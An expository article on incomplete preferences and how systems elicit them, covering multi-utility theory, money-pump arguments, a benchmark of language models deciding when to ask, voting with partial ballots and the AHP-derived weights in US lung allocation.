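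For an adviser, the difference between parity and incomparability mainly affects how to describe the choice. Someone whose options are on a par can still compare them and choose for good reasons, which on Chang's view is impossible if the options are incomparable.

### Many utility functions for one person

One utility function can't represent a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. A set of utility functions can. In the definition that McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, use, a set U represents a person's preferences if

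x is at least as good as y for her if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

The invented numbers below give one function that emphasises creative work and another that emphasises security.

| Career | u₁ (creative work) | u₂ (security) |
|---|---|---|
| Clarinet | 10 | 4 |
| Law | 6 | 8 |
| Law with a raise | 6.5 | 8.5 |

Both functions rank the better-paid law career above the ordinary one, so she prefers it. They rank the clarinet and law in opposite orders, even with the raise, so she has no preference between the clarinet and either law career. She would be indifferent between two careers only if each function gave them equal utility.

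Economists have long doubted completeness. McCarthy and colleagues note that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern expected utility theory, called it "very dubious" whether assuming completeness was appropriate. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) develops a version of their theory that doesn't need this assumption. An Aumann utility is a single function that gives one gamble a higher expected value than another whenever the person strictly prefers the first. The reverse doesn't hold, so one gamble may have a higher expected value even when the person has no preference between the two. Someone who maximises such a function never picks an option when she prefers another, but the function doesn't show where her preferences are incomplete.

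Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that a set of utility functions can exactly represent incomplete preferences over gambles if the preferences meet the other standard conditions. They must be transitive and continuous, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble must not change which one the person prefers. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, connected the two approaches by showing that every function in the set can be an Aumann utility. McCarthy and colleagues found that continuity is not always enough in abstract spaces with uncountably many dimensions, but this doesn't affect an adviser with a finite list of outcomes. Philosophers use such sets too. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, discusses how someone should decide when a set of functions represents her values.

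### Missing answers or missing preferences

A constraint-based system also keeps a set of utility functions, the feasible utility set, while it asks questions. This set has the same mathematical form as one that represents incomplete preferences, but a different meaning. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) calls the two possibilities "absence of knowledge" and "knowledge of absence". In the first case, the person has a complete ranking, but the system doesn't have full information about it yet. In the second, the system has information that she has no ranking of certain options.

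For the laptop buyer in the introduction, the first answer left only laptops A and B and put w, the weight on speed, between 0.5 and 1. Minimax regret then favoured A, with a possible loss of up to 10 points.

Suppose first that she has a definite weight, say 0.55. Asking her to choose between A and B then helps, because if she picks B, w is at most 0.625 and the system can recommend B with no regret. If it had stopped earlier and recommended A, she would have lost 6 points by her own standards, so the bound of 10 correctly indicated that a real loss was possible.

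Now suppose that her weight is no more definite than the range from 0.5 to 1. She cares about speed at least as much as battery life, but her preferences don't determine how much more. A form with only two buttons forces her to rank two laptops that she had not ranked. If she presses A, the system infers that w is at least 0.625 and recommends A with a maximum regret of zero. If she happens to press B, it recommends B, also with a maximum regret of zero.

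The regret figures also mean something different here. The possible loss of 10 points from choosing A is the loss to someone with a weight of 0.5, and she isn't that person. Neither laptop goes against her preferences, so she isn't missing a better choice. Reducing the figure to zero makes the model of her more precise but doesn't improve the advice.

The extra question may still be useful, since people often construct preferences while answering, and she may welcome help forming one. But the system should then tell her she is making a decision, because a question phrased as a request for information suggests she already knows the answer.

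Most software assumes the first case. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) develops its questions for someone who answers all of them and never gets tired. When someone hesitates or can't answer, it treats the response as incomplete information and suggests looking for models that fit the answers given so far. That is sensible if the person is tired, but it provides no way to record that they have considered the question and have no preference. Researchers who combine several people's preferences have been more careful about this distinction. Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation*, distinguish gaps left by unfinished elicitation from incomparability between options judged on several criteria. *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight* deals only with preferences that are themselves incomplete.

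Choices alone won't show which case a system is facing. Someone who presses buttons arbitrarily because she has no ranking can look just like someone with a slight preference and unstable answers. A better form would let her say that the options are equally good, that she can't compare them, that she needs more information, or that she would rather not be the one to decide. The coin option in the kidney study combined all four. Needing more information should be a separate option because people who choose it, like some of those Keswani and colleagues interviewed, might form a preference if they learned more facts, while more questions about their values wouldn't help.

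If a user says she can't compare two laptops, the system can offer a slightly better version of one to check whether they are tied. If she still can't compare them, the system should stop asking, show her both laptops and explain that A is faster and B has the better battery. If the software has to act without her, it needs an openly stated rule for choosing, such as a coin flip.

### Can a gap cost money?

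There would be a good reason for a system to ignore gaps in people's preferences if having them were irrational. The main argument that it is irrational is a money pump, like the one against cyclic preferences. Suppose a woman has a law job and has no preference between it and a clarinet job. She also has no preference between the clarinet job and the same law job at $1,000 less a year. Someone offers to swap her law job for the clarinet job, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer what she has. Then he offers her the law job at the lower salary, and she accepts again. She has lost $1,000 a year, although she could have kept her original job.

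Nothing forced her to accept either offer, so this pump is weaker than the one against cycles, where each trade looks like an improvement. The main reply is that she can avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule for choosing among the plans a person now finds acceptable: she avoids any that was earlier strictly worse than another of them. At the second offer, she remembers that she could have kept the better-paid law job, so she turns down the worse one and keeps the clarinet job. The post proves that following such a rule protects people with incomplete preferences from sure losses, even under uncertainty.

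Defenders of the money pump answer that the original job is no longer available, so it is a sunk cost and should not affect her second choice. With that principle and some further assumptions, they can construct a longer series of offers in which she is rationally required to make a losing trade. But the reply depends on rejecting that principle. *There are no coherence theorems* argues more generally that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, depend on substantive assumptions that may well be false. Remembering a better offer seems reasonable, so the argument doesn't show that her gap is a mistake.

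Another problem, raised by a commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, is that someone who follows the rule may make her first choice arbitrarily and then act as if her preferences were complete. When she refuses the lower-paid law job, an elicitation system may infer that she prefers playing the clarinet, but she refused only because of what she was offered earlier.

Even if a money pump could exploit her lack of a preference between law and the clarinet, an adviser could not infer from this which one to rank first. Either ranking would protect her from the loss equally well.

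### Language models that ask too often

Many missing preferences make no difference to the decision, and a good adviser doesn't ask about them. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise such cases. A model should act if at least one action is acceptable under every possible completion of the preferences. It should ask if each completion allows some action but no single action is acceptable under all of them. If no action satisfies the requirements, it should propose the permitted change to them with the lowest penalty.

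The system should keep asking the laptop buyer questions while either A or B could still be best for her, and act once only one of them can be. If her budget is too small for any laptop in the shop, more questions about speed won't help, and the system should suggest the smallest budget increase that would make one affordable.

Li and colleagues wrote 4,320 tasks about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people. They paired tasks that had the same kind of uncertainty, so that the model could act at once in one but had to ask or propose a change in the other. In the tasks about missing preferences, the researchers hid a single comparison from a complete ranking. They used exact solvers to determine the right answers.

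OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of the tasks and got both halves right in 85.6% of the pairs. The models were good at detecting that something was missing but much worse at identifying when it didn't matter. Of GPT-6 Astra's 321 errors, 303 were in tasks where it should simply have acted. The same was true of 468 of the 551 errors by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

The instructions also affected the decisions. On a subset of 2,160 tasks, the researchers specified exactly what an answer had to contain, then also asked the models for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

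| Correct decisions | Original instructions | Exact contents specified | Evidence also required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7% | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

Working through each possibility probably helps a model determine that they all lead to the same action. The share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that were fully correct rose much more, from 50.8% to 97.5%, but a good part of that increase came from clearer formatting. Under the original instructions, the model identified every task in the full set that needed a changed requirement, but it never put the resulting action in the field that the checking program read.

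Every hidden comparison in this test had an answer, so asking for it always worked. The rule for acting would also be right for someone with incomplete preferences, because an option that is best under every function in the set is best for her whether the set represents the system's ignorance or her own lack of a ranking. But the rule for asking would be wrong for her, because if she has no ranking of A and B, the system will ask her to choose between them and treat whatever she says as a preference she already had.

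## Elections: finding a group's choice from partial rankings

When a voter ranks only some of the candidates, she may have no preference among the rest or may not have stated one. In *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, Lu and Boutilier (2020) assume that she has a complete ranking and has reported only part of it. They extend minimax regret from one person's decision to a group's. In the car-rental problem, the customer's utilities determined how much she could lose, but for a group, a voting rule has to determine the loss.

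Their experiments use the Borda count. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and 0 to her third, and the candidate with the highest total wins. With m candidates, the points run from m − 1 down to 0.

### What a partial ballot leaves open

Suppose three voters are choosing between a, b and c. One ranks them a, b, c and another ranks them b, a, c. The third has said only that she prefers a to c. A completion of her ranking is a full ranking that agrees with everything she has said. There are three, one for each place she could put b.

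| Third voter's full ranking | Points for a, b, c | Winner | Regret of choosing a | Regret of choosing b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c | 4, 5, 0 | b | 1 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 5, 4, 0 | a | 0 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 5, 3, 1 | a | 0 | 2 |

A possible winner wins under at least one completion, and a necessary winner wins under all of them. Here a and b are possible winners and nobody is a necessary winner, so these concepts rule out c but don't determine a winner. The system can still recommend a because it has the lowest maximum regret, 1, compared with 2 for b and 5 for c. Asking the third voter to compare a and b would determine the winner. If she prefers a, then a wins under both remaining completions, and if she prefers b, her ranking must be b, a, c and b wins. Asking her to compare b and c might not be enough, because if she prefers b, either a or b could still win.

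Larger elections have far too many completions to list. If each of 100 voters leaves the order of three candidates open, there are 6¹⁰⁰. But a Borda total is a sum over ballots, so the imagined adversary can complete each ballot separately. To maximize a rival's lead over candidate a, he puts the rival as far above a as each ballot allows. If a voter has already said she prefers a to the rival, he puts as few candidates as possible between the two. In the example, b scores 1 point less than a on the first ballot, 1 more on the second and up to 2 less on the third, so a can lead b by at most 2 points.

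This shortcut doesn't work for every rule. Copeland's rule counts how many rivals each candidate beats in head-to-head majority votes. Calculating minimax regret for it is co-NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Minimax regret may also recommend a candidate who can't win. Lu and Boutilier show this with 2-approval, in which each voter gives one point to each of her two favourites. In a five-voter version of their example, one voter's favourites are a and b, and another's are b and c. Each of the other three has said she prefers a to b and d, and c to b and e. Either a or c must therefore come first on each of these three ballots, and b can't be in the top two. So b gets exactly 2 points, while at least one of a and c must get 3 or more. Minimax regret still selects b, because b can trail the winner by at most 2 points, whereas a and c could each trail by 3.

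Lu and Boutilier don't consider this a problem, since b is a safe compromise, and they point out that a group can restrict the choice to possible winners if it prefers. Still, it would be hard to explain to voters why the winner is someone a full count could never have elected. It is better to ask another question, as with the apartment that couldn't be the renter's favourite.

*Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (2019) mentions two alternatives to assuming the worst about missing rankings. One treats each missing comparison as equally likely to go either way, and the other predicts it from other voters' ballots. Prediction could remove the need to ask voters many questions, but a voter with unusual views might reasonably object to having her ballot filled in from other people's.

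### Which voter to ask, and what

With a group, the system has to choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. Lu and Boutilier adapt the current-solution strategy from the car-rental problem. The system asks the question that would most reduce the regret between the recommended candidate and the strongest rival if the answer is favourable. If a voter hasn't ranked the two, the system can ask her to compare them. If she has, it can ask about a candidate who might belong between them.

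Voters can also answer next-choice questions, in which each names her favourite, then her second choice, and so on. Suppose there are 12 candidates and every voter has named three. The most useful voter to ask has named neither the recommended candidate nor the rival. In the worst case, the rival is fourth on her ballot and the recommended candidate is last, so if she names the recommended candidate next, the regret falls by 9 points. The possible reduction is 8 points for a voter who has named only the rival and 1 point for a voter who has named only the recommended candidate. Asking a voter who has named both cannot reduce the regret.

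Lu and Boutilier simulated voters using two sets of real rankings. One has 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The other comes from Ireland's 2002 election in Dublin North, a constituency with 12 candidates. The table shows the average number of answers per voter needed to prove who had won under the Borda count.

| | Sushi | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, current solution | 11.8 | 18.6 |
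| Comparisons that reveal most about the rankings | 20.6 | 31.8 |
| Random comparisons | 20.6 | 31.2 |
| Comparisons for full rankings | 25 | 33 |
| Next choices, current solution | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Next choices, everyone in turn | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Next choices, random voters | 5.5 | 8.4 |

Finding the winner with certainty took about half the comparisons needed for full rankings, 47% for the sushi data and 56% for the Dublin data. Choosing questions to learn as much as possible about the rankings worked no better than choosing them at random, presumably because many answers concerned candidates with no chance of winning.

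Accepting an approximate result saved many more comparisons. In Dublin, 5.8 comparisons per voter, or 18% of those needed for full rankings, reduced minimax regret to 18% of its starting value. The other two strategies needed 24 to 26 comparisons per voter. However, the starting value is 11 points per voter, because before anyone answers, the chosen candidate could be last on every ballot and a rival first. After the reduction, the elected candidate could still score about 2 points per voter less than the best candidate, as if every voter ranked the best candidate two places higher.

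The savings depend on how much voters agree. In further tests with artificial rankings of 20 candidates, the system needed few questions when voters had similar rankings and nearly complete ballots when their rankings were random.

With next-choice questions, the current-solution strategy saved only 0.8 to 1.4 answers per voter compared with asking everyone in turn. It also makes people wait for one another, since each answer affects who gets the next question. Most groups would probably do better to keep asking everyone at once for one more choice until the result is certain. Kalech and colleagues had already proposed this method.

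The Dublin test also used only the 3,662 ballots, out of 43,942, that ranked all 12 candidates. The other 92% of voters ranked fewer, and a shorter procedure would matter most to them. Some may have had no preferences among the remaining candidates, in which case more questions would have produced arbitrary answers. The simulated voters, by contrast, always had a complete ranking and reported it correctly.

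Lu and Boutilier also choose several winners at once, such as three kinds of sushi for a party where each guest will eat only her favourite of the three. Finding the best set is hard even with complete rankings, so their software adds one item at a time, always the one that gives the smallest maximum regret. This method almost always found the minimax-regret set. About 20 comparisons per guest reduced regret to zero, and about 10 brought it close to zero.

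### Rules that need nearly everything

No choice of questions can guarantee such savings. In *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) calculated how many bits of information voters must send in the worst case under the best possible procedure. Under plurality, where the candidate with the most first choices wins, each voter only has to name one candidate, which takes about 3.6 bits when there are 12 candidates. The Borda count and Copeland's rule can require essentially complete rankings, which take about 29 bits per voter for the same 12 candidates.

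Instant-runoff voting falls in between. This rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. A system can run it by asking everyone for a favourite and then asking only the supporters of each eliminated candidate for another. When c candidates remain, the weakest has at most 1/c of the votes. With 12 candidates, the average voter therefore gives at most

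1 + 1/12 + 1/11 + … + 1/3 ≈ 2.6

answers, compared with 11 for a full ranking. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, proved that no procedure can improve on this one by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They argue that such limits matter more in practice than limits on computing time, because a machine does the computing but voters have to do the communicating.

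The worst-case number of questions is a harsh standard when even a perfectly informed questioner would have needed nearly all the rankings. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) instead compares the number of next-choice questions asked with the fewest that could have proved the result in hindsight. For plurality, the best achievable worst-case ratio is 2. If just over half of the voters name the same candidate, their answers alone prove the result, but the questioner doesn't know in advance which voters those are.

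The ratio can be much worse for Condorcet rules, which elect any candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head. Shah and Yu construct elections in which almost half of the voters, including two decisive ones, give the same answers until their last two places. The system therefore has to question nearly all of them almost to the end, although two complete ballots from this group would have been enough. As a result, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of candidates. But in tests on more than 7,000 real elections and other sets of rankings, a simple method typically needed only about twice the minimum, even for Condorcet rules.

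### What rankings leave out

Even complete rankings don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose three voters rank four candidates in the orders b, a, c, d; c, a, d, b; and d, a, b, c. The Borda count elects a with 6 points, and the others get 4 each. If each voter gives the candidates utilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, in order of preference, a is also the best choice for the group, with a total utility of 1.2 compared with 0.6 for each rival. But the same ballots could come from voters who care only about their favourites, with utilities of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The Borda count would still elect a, although its total utility would be 0 and each rival's would be 1.

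Distortion measures this problem. It is the largest possible ratio of the best candidate's total utility to the winner's, over all utilities that fit the rankings. The example shows that the Borda count has unlimited distortion. With m candidates, plurality has a distortion of at most m² if each voter's utilities add up to 1. The winner gets at least 1/m of the first choices, and each of those voters has a utility of at least 1/m for the winner. With n voters, the winner's total is therefore at least n/m², while no candidate's total can exceed n.

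In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) studied how much it would help to ask voters a few questions about the strength of their preferences. The table compares the guarantees for large numbers of candidates, ignoring constant factors.

| Questions about intensity, per voter | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| None | m² |
| None, but the rule may choose partly at random | √m |
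| One | m |
| About log m | √m |
| About (log m)² | a constant |

No deterministic rule that uses only rankings can do better than the first row. In the simplest method with questions, each voter reports how much she values each of her top k candidates, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Its distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/k. With m = 12 candidates, that bound is 12 for one question per voter and 3.75 for four, compared with 144 for plurality.

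The methods in the last two rows search each voter's ranking for the point where the value she places on her choices drops. One question might be whether she values her sixth choice at least half as much as her favourite, and her answer determines whether the search moves up or down the list. The guarantees still hold, in weaker form, if the values voters give are wrong by up to a constant factor.

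Rankings alone work much better if people's preferences have a geometric structure. In the metric version of the problem, voters and candidates are points in a space, and each voter wants a winner close to her. The best rules then have a distortion of 3, however many candidates there are, according to *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026). *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) illustrates why no rule without a random element can do better, using two voters who disagree about two candidates. Suppose a and b are 2 kilometres apart and the rule picks a. The voter who prefers b may live exactly at b, and the one who prefers a may live just on a's side of the midpoint. The voters' total distance is then about 3 kilometres to a and 1 to b.

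Worst-case distortion is a questionable guide to choosing a rule, because it favours plurality, which ignores everything but first choices. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, show that this advantage disappears if voters' rankings reflect their utilities with some random error. A voter is then more likely to misorder candidates she values almost equally, so a large number of rankings contains some information about how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. With such rankings, rules that use only first choices do worse than the Borda count or Copeland's rule.

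Calculating distortion also requires adding up different people's utilities, although the standard gamble doesn't put them on a common scale. Scaling each voter's utilities to sum to 1 creates a common scale, but this is a decision to give all voters equal weight, and no voter's answers can show that the scale measures their feelings correctly.

### Voters and questioners who cheat

Voters may also have reasons to misreport their rankings. *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) summarises the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that with three or more candidates, a voter can sometimes get a better result under any reasonable voting rule by submitting a false ballot. A rule that always follows the same person's ballot, for instance, does not count as reasonable.

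Asking questions one at a time can make lying easier. Suppose two voters rank four candidates in the order b, a, c, d. A third voter's true ranking is a, b, c, d, but she has named only a so far. Under the Borda count, a now has 7 points and b has 6, plus whatever the third voter gives b. The system asks for her second choice. If she truthfully says b, then b wins by 8 to 7. If she falsely says c, then b can reach at most 7, so a has a maximum regret of zero and the system stops and elects a.

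On an ordinary ballot, a voter must decide whether to lie without knowing how close the result is. If she knows that an elicitation system asks questions only while the result is still open, she can infer from being asked that her answer may matter. She can learn even more from a comparison query, because the two candidates in it are often the leaders. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Vote Elicitation*, found that elicitation creates these extra opportunities for manipulation and showed how to restrict the procedure to prevent them. One simple precaution is to ask everyone the same questions at the same time, but this requires more questions. Lu and Boutilier acknowledge that their methods don't deal with strategic voters.

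The questioner can cheat too, even if every voter is honest. Dey (2017), in *Manipulative Elicitation*, gives an example with plurality. Of 100 voters, 99 rank x first and one ranks w first. The questioner asks each voter only about w and the candidates that voter ranks below w. The answers prove that w has at least one first choice. In the worst case for w, a rival has the other 99, so w's maximum regret is 99 − 1 = 98. Every other candidate's maximum regret is 100, because w could still have all 100 first choices. Minimax regret therefore elects w.

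Dey proposes requiring a minimum number of voters to compare each pair of candidates. This makes it computationally hard in general to find a set of questions that elects a chosen candidate. Publishing the maximum regret would also help, because a regret of 98 with 100 voters shows that the election is far from decided. The manipulation fails if the organisers have promised to keep asking questions until regret is close to zero.

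### Whose standard the regret measures

A low regret is reassuring only to people who accept the voting rule used to calculate it. In the election with four candidates, electing a has a regret of zero under Borda but 1 under plurality. That is the highest plurality regret possible with those ballots, because a has no first-place votes and each of the other candidates has one. Asking the voters more questions can't resolve the difference between the two rules, since the rankings are already complete.

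With one customer, the system tries to estimate numbers that describe what she wants, and her answers can show that the estimates are wrong. A group of voters has no ranking of its own against which to check a Borda score. The voters' answers are about the candidates, so they don't justify the rule for combining those answers. The organisers could ask people to vote on the rule, but they would need a rule for counting that vote.

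One reply is that public agreement is justification enough. If the members of a club adopt the Borda count before they know who is standing, a system that finds the Borda winner with fewer questions carries out their decision. This defence of the software is convincing, even if the members chose a poor rule, as long as the system continues until regret is zero, because it then elects someone who would have won, or tied for first place, in a full count.

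A voting rule determines who wins a full count, but not how bad it is to choose a candidate who narrowly loses, so agreeing on a rule gives less guidance about when to stop early. Lu and Boutilier note that any voting rule can be expressed by scoring the winner 1 and everyone else 0. With that score, all three candidates in the first example have a maximum regret of 1, even c, who can't win. Candidate a has the lowest maximum regret under the usual Borda points, although both scores elect the same winner whenever the ballots are complete. *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (2020) makes a similar point about Copeland's rule, which has several possible scores, none of them very meaningful as a measure of the group's welfare.

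A club that wants to save its members time by stopping early should therefore agree in advance on the score and the acceptable level of regret, as well as the rule. Public agreement on such numbers is possible in principle. For example, a community exercise helped set the weights for allocating lungs in the United States.

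## Lung transplants in the United States: weights drawn from community comparisons

When a donor's lungs become available in the United States, software ranks the patients who could receive them, and their hospitals get the offer in that order. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the ranking rules under federal supervision, used to sort patients into classes. One boundary between classes was a circle around the donor hospital, so a few miles could change a patient's class. In 2019 the network began developing a score that adds up points for urgency, distance and other attributes.

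To help choose the weights for such a score, the network's lung committee asked patients, doctors and others to compare the attributes in pairs, then used the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) to turn their answers into numbers.

### From ratings to weights

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed AHP. A participant looks at two criteria, says which is more important, and rates the difference from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). For example, she might rate a over b at 3, b over c at 3 and a over c at 5. These ratings go into a table along with their reciprocals, so b over a is 1/3.

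| | a | b | c | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.64 |
| b | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| c | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of the product of its three ratings. Each row's weight is its geometric mean divided by the sum of all three means, 3.87. Saaty's procedure uses the table's main eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three criteria.

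Her ratings are slightly inconsistent. If a is three times as important as b, and b three times as important as c, then a should be nine times as important as c, but she said five. AHP measures the inconsistency by multiplying each rating in a row by its column's weight and adding the results. For a, this gives 1 × 0.637 + 3 × 0.258 + 5 × 0.105 = 1.94, which is 3.04 times a's own weight. With perfectly consistent ratings, it would be exactly 3 times, the number of criteria. The consistency index is (3.04 − 3)/(3 − 1), or about 0.02. Random ratings of three criteria have an average index of about 0.58, so hers is about 3% of that, within the usual limit of 10%.

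A constraint-based system that used only the order of the same person's criteria would have much less information about her preferences. If a counts at least as much as b, and b at least as much as c, a's weight can be anywhere from one third to 1. All the precision beyond that comes from the rating scale. If we replace each rating with its square root, so that 3 becomes 1.73 and 5 becomes 2.24, the weights become 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. The order is the same and the ratings are even more consistent, so the consistency check can't show which set of numbers describes her better.

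The scale also ends at 9, but someone who rates a over b at 5 and b over c at 5 would have to rate a over c at 25 to be consistent. If she chooses 9, she narrowly fails the check, although she has done nothing wrong.

The best-known criticism of AHP is that adding an option can reverse the ranking of the others, even if the weights stay the same. In its classic form, the method divides each option's score on a criterion by the total for all the options. Suppose two patients score 2 and 8 on one criterion and 9 and 3 on another, with equal weights. The first patient gets (0.20 + 0.75)/2 = 0.475 and the second 0.525. If a third patient identical to the second joins the list, the totals change, and the first patient now leads the second by 0.356 to 0.322. Minimax regret can also reverse its choices when a third car is added to the list. The lung score avoids this problem because it rates each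 patient on fixed scales from 0 to 1, so another patient's arrival doesn't change anyone's points.

AHP's great advantage is its speed. Participants rate all 15 pairs of the six criteria. Five ratings would be enough to calculate the weights, but the other ten help average out participants' mistakes.

### What the lung community said

*Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the results for lungs. The exercise was open to anyone, and 196 people took part. Of these, 44% were professionals at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or family members, mostly transplant recipients and their relatives. Those who finished in one sitting took eight minutes on average, or about 30 seconds for each of the 16 comparisons. Fifteen comparisons were between the six main attributes, and one was between two kinds of efficiency.

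The committee members did the same exercise. The network also hired the research firm RTI International to work out which weights the existing rules implied. RTI used records of past rankings to find a points system that approximated those rankings. Economists call this revealed preference analysis because it infers priorities from decisions, while AHP asks people to state them.

| Attribute | Past policy | Committee | Community |
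|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Survival after the transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% |
| Age (under 18) | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| Biology (how hard it is to find a matching donor) | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Having once donated an organ | not included | 9% | 11% |
| Placement efficiency (distance) | 81% | 9% | 10% |

The committee's column adds up to only 91%. Alcorn says the committee gave 54% to the three equity attributes (age, biology and past donation), but their weights here add up to 45%. Biology ranked third for the committee, so its weight was probably 19%, not 10%.

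Some rows mean different things in different columns. The old rules put adults before children for lungs from adult donors, so the 4% weight on age counted against children, whereas the community's 22% favors them. Biology in the old rules covered only whether the donor's blood type was identical to the patient's or just compatible, but the exercise also included height and antibodies.

The community's weights give equal influence to six groups of participants. The four smallest groups had about 49 people in total but determined two thirds of the result. Counting every participant equally would instead have favoured the views of hospital professionals. The choice affects the weights because the groups disagreed. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors and offer them to hospitals, ranked past donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second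 to last. Only hospital professionals ranked medical urgency first.

The old score for lung patients counted urgency twice as much as survival after the transplant. When asked to weigh only these two, hospital professionals gave urgency 56% of the weight, while the general public gave it 36%. Alcorn also found wide disagreement within groups, with some patients and professionals giving extreme ratings in each direction. Averaging hides this disagreement. If half of the participants rate urgency over survival at 5 and the other half do the reverse, the geometric mean is 1, and AHP gives the two equal weights even though nobody thought they were equally important.

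### Why distance weighed 81% and 10%

Much of the gap between 81% and 10% comes from the range of distances, so it doesn't show a complete rejection of the old rules. In the additive model from the introduction, an attribute's weight measures how much it matters to go from its worst level to its best. Alcorn explains in a footnote that the 81% comes from comparing a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, too far for a donor lung to travel in practice. With less extreme distances, distance still had the largest weight of any attribute, but that weight was far below 81%.

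Suppose the old rules subtracted the same number of points for every mile, so that 81 points were lost at 4,415 miles, and that all the other attributes together were worth 19 points.

| Longest distance considered (nautical miles) | Points at stake | Weight of distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4,415 | 81 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 18.3 | 49% |
| 500 | 9.2 | 33% |
| 250 | 4.6 | 19% |

Every row describes the same rules and would rank any two patients within 250 miles of the donor in the same order. If every mile counted equally, a range of about 115 miles would bring the weight down to the community's 10%. The old rules drew circles instead of treating every mile equally, but a weight still can't be interpreted without knowing the range it covers.

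Participants in the lung exercise compared goals such as improving placement efficiency and increasing access for children. Two people who would agree about every actual patient could still give different ratings if, when considering placement efficiency, one pictured a short drive and the other a flight across the country. The consistency check doesn't detect this, because each person's ratings can be consistent with one another.

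The community probably wanted distance to count for less, since five of the six groups ranked efficiency near the bottom. But the figures in the table can't show how much less.

The same problem affected survival after the transplant. Participants rated the importance of a patient's chance of living at least a year, and some commented that a year was too short. The final score uses expected survival over five years instead, which seems a better measure, but the community's 19% weight was for one-year survival.

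### The same exercise for kidneys

The network repeated the exercise for kidneys in early 2022. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 431 people took part. This time the questions described patients, such as someone who urgently needs a kidney because she can no longer have dialysis, or someone a short drive from the donor hospital. Four days after the exercise opened, the organisers changed the description of the nearby patient, telling participants to assume that the other patient was very far away and that the kidney would need a very long flight. This set the range of distances for later participants, but earlier participants might have imagined a much shorter trip.

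Medical urgency came first overall and placement efficiency last. Some commenters questioned the comparisons. One participant objected to comparing a child with a patient chosen for long expected survival, because a child would normally be expected to survive longer. The attributes overlap, so a score that adds them up may count the same advantage twice.

This exercise had more participants than the lung exercise, but a smaller share were patients (10% compared with 31%). Hospital professionals made up 65%. Larkin also gives results that count six groups equally. The general public made up about 1% of participants, so in those results about four people had as much influence as some 280 hospital professionals. One unusual answer could noticeably change the weights of a group that small.

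According to both reports, the exercise is not a public opinion survey, and the committees should read the comments alongside the ratings. This is good advice because the participants chose to take part, and one round of ratings doesn't show how stable each person's judgments were.

### The score in use

Before proposing a policy, the committee compared the community's weights with its own, the old policy and the legal requirements, and chose sets of weights to simulate. The lung score took effect on March 9, 2023. The table also includes the weights after an emergency change in 2026, which OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* sets out in full.

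| Attribute | Community, 2020 | Score, 2023 | Score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after the transplant | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Age (under 18) | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Biology | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Having once donated an organ | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 10% | 15% |

Like the community's weights, the 2023 weights treat urgency and survival equally, give children a large bonus, and assign 10% to efficiency. But urgency and survival together account for half of all points, compared with 37% in the community's results, and past donors get less than half the weight the community gave them. AOPO, the association of organ procurement organisations, supported the emphasis on saving lives to the extent that the simulations behind it were accurate, and asked for a critical review once the score was in use.

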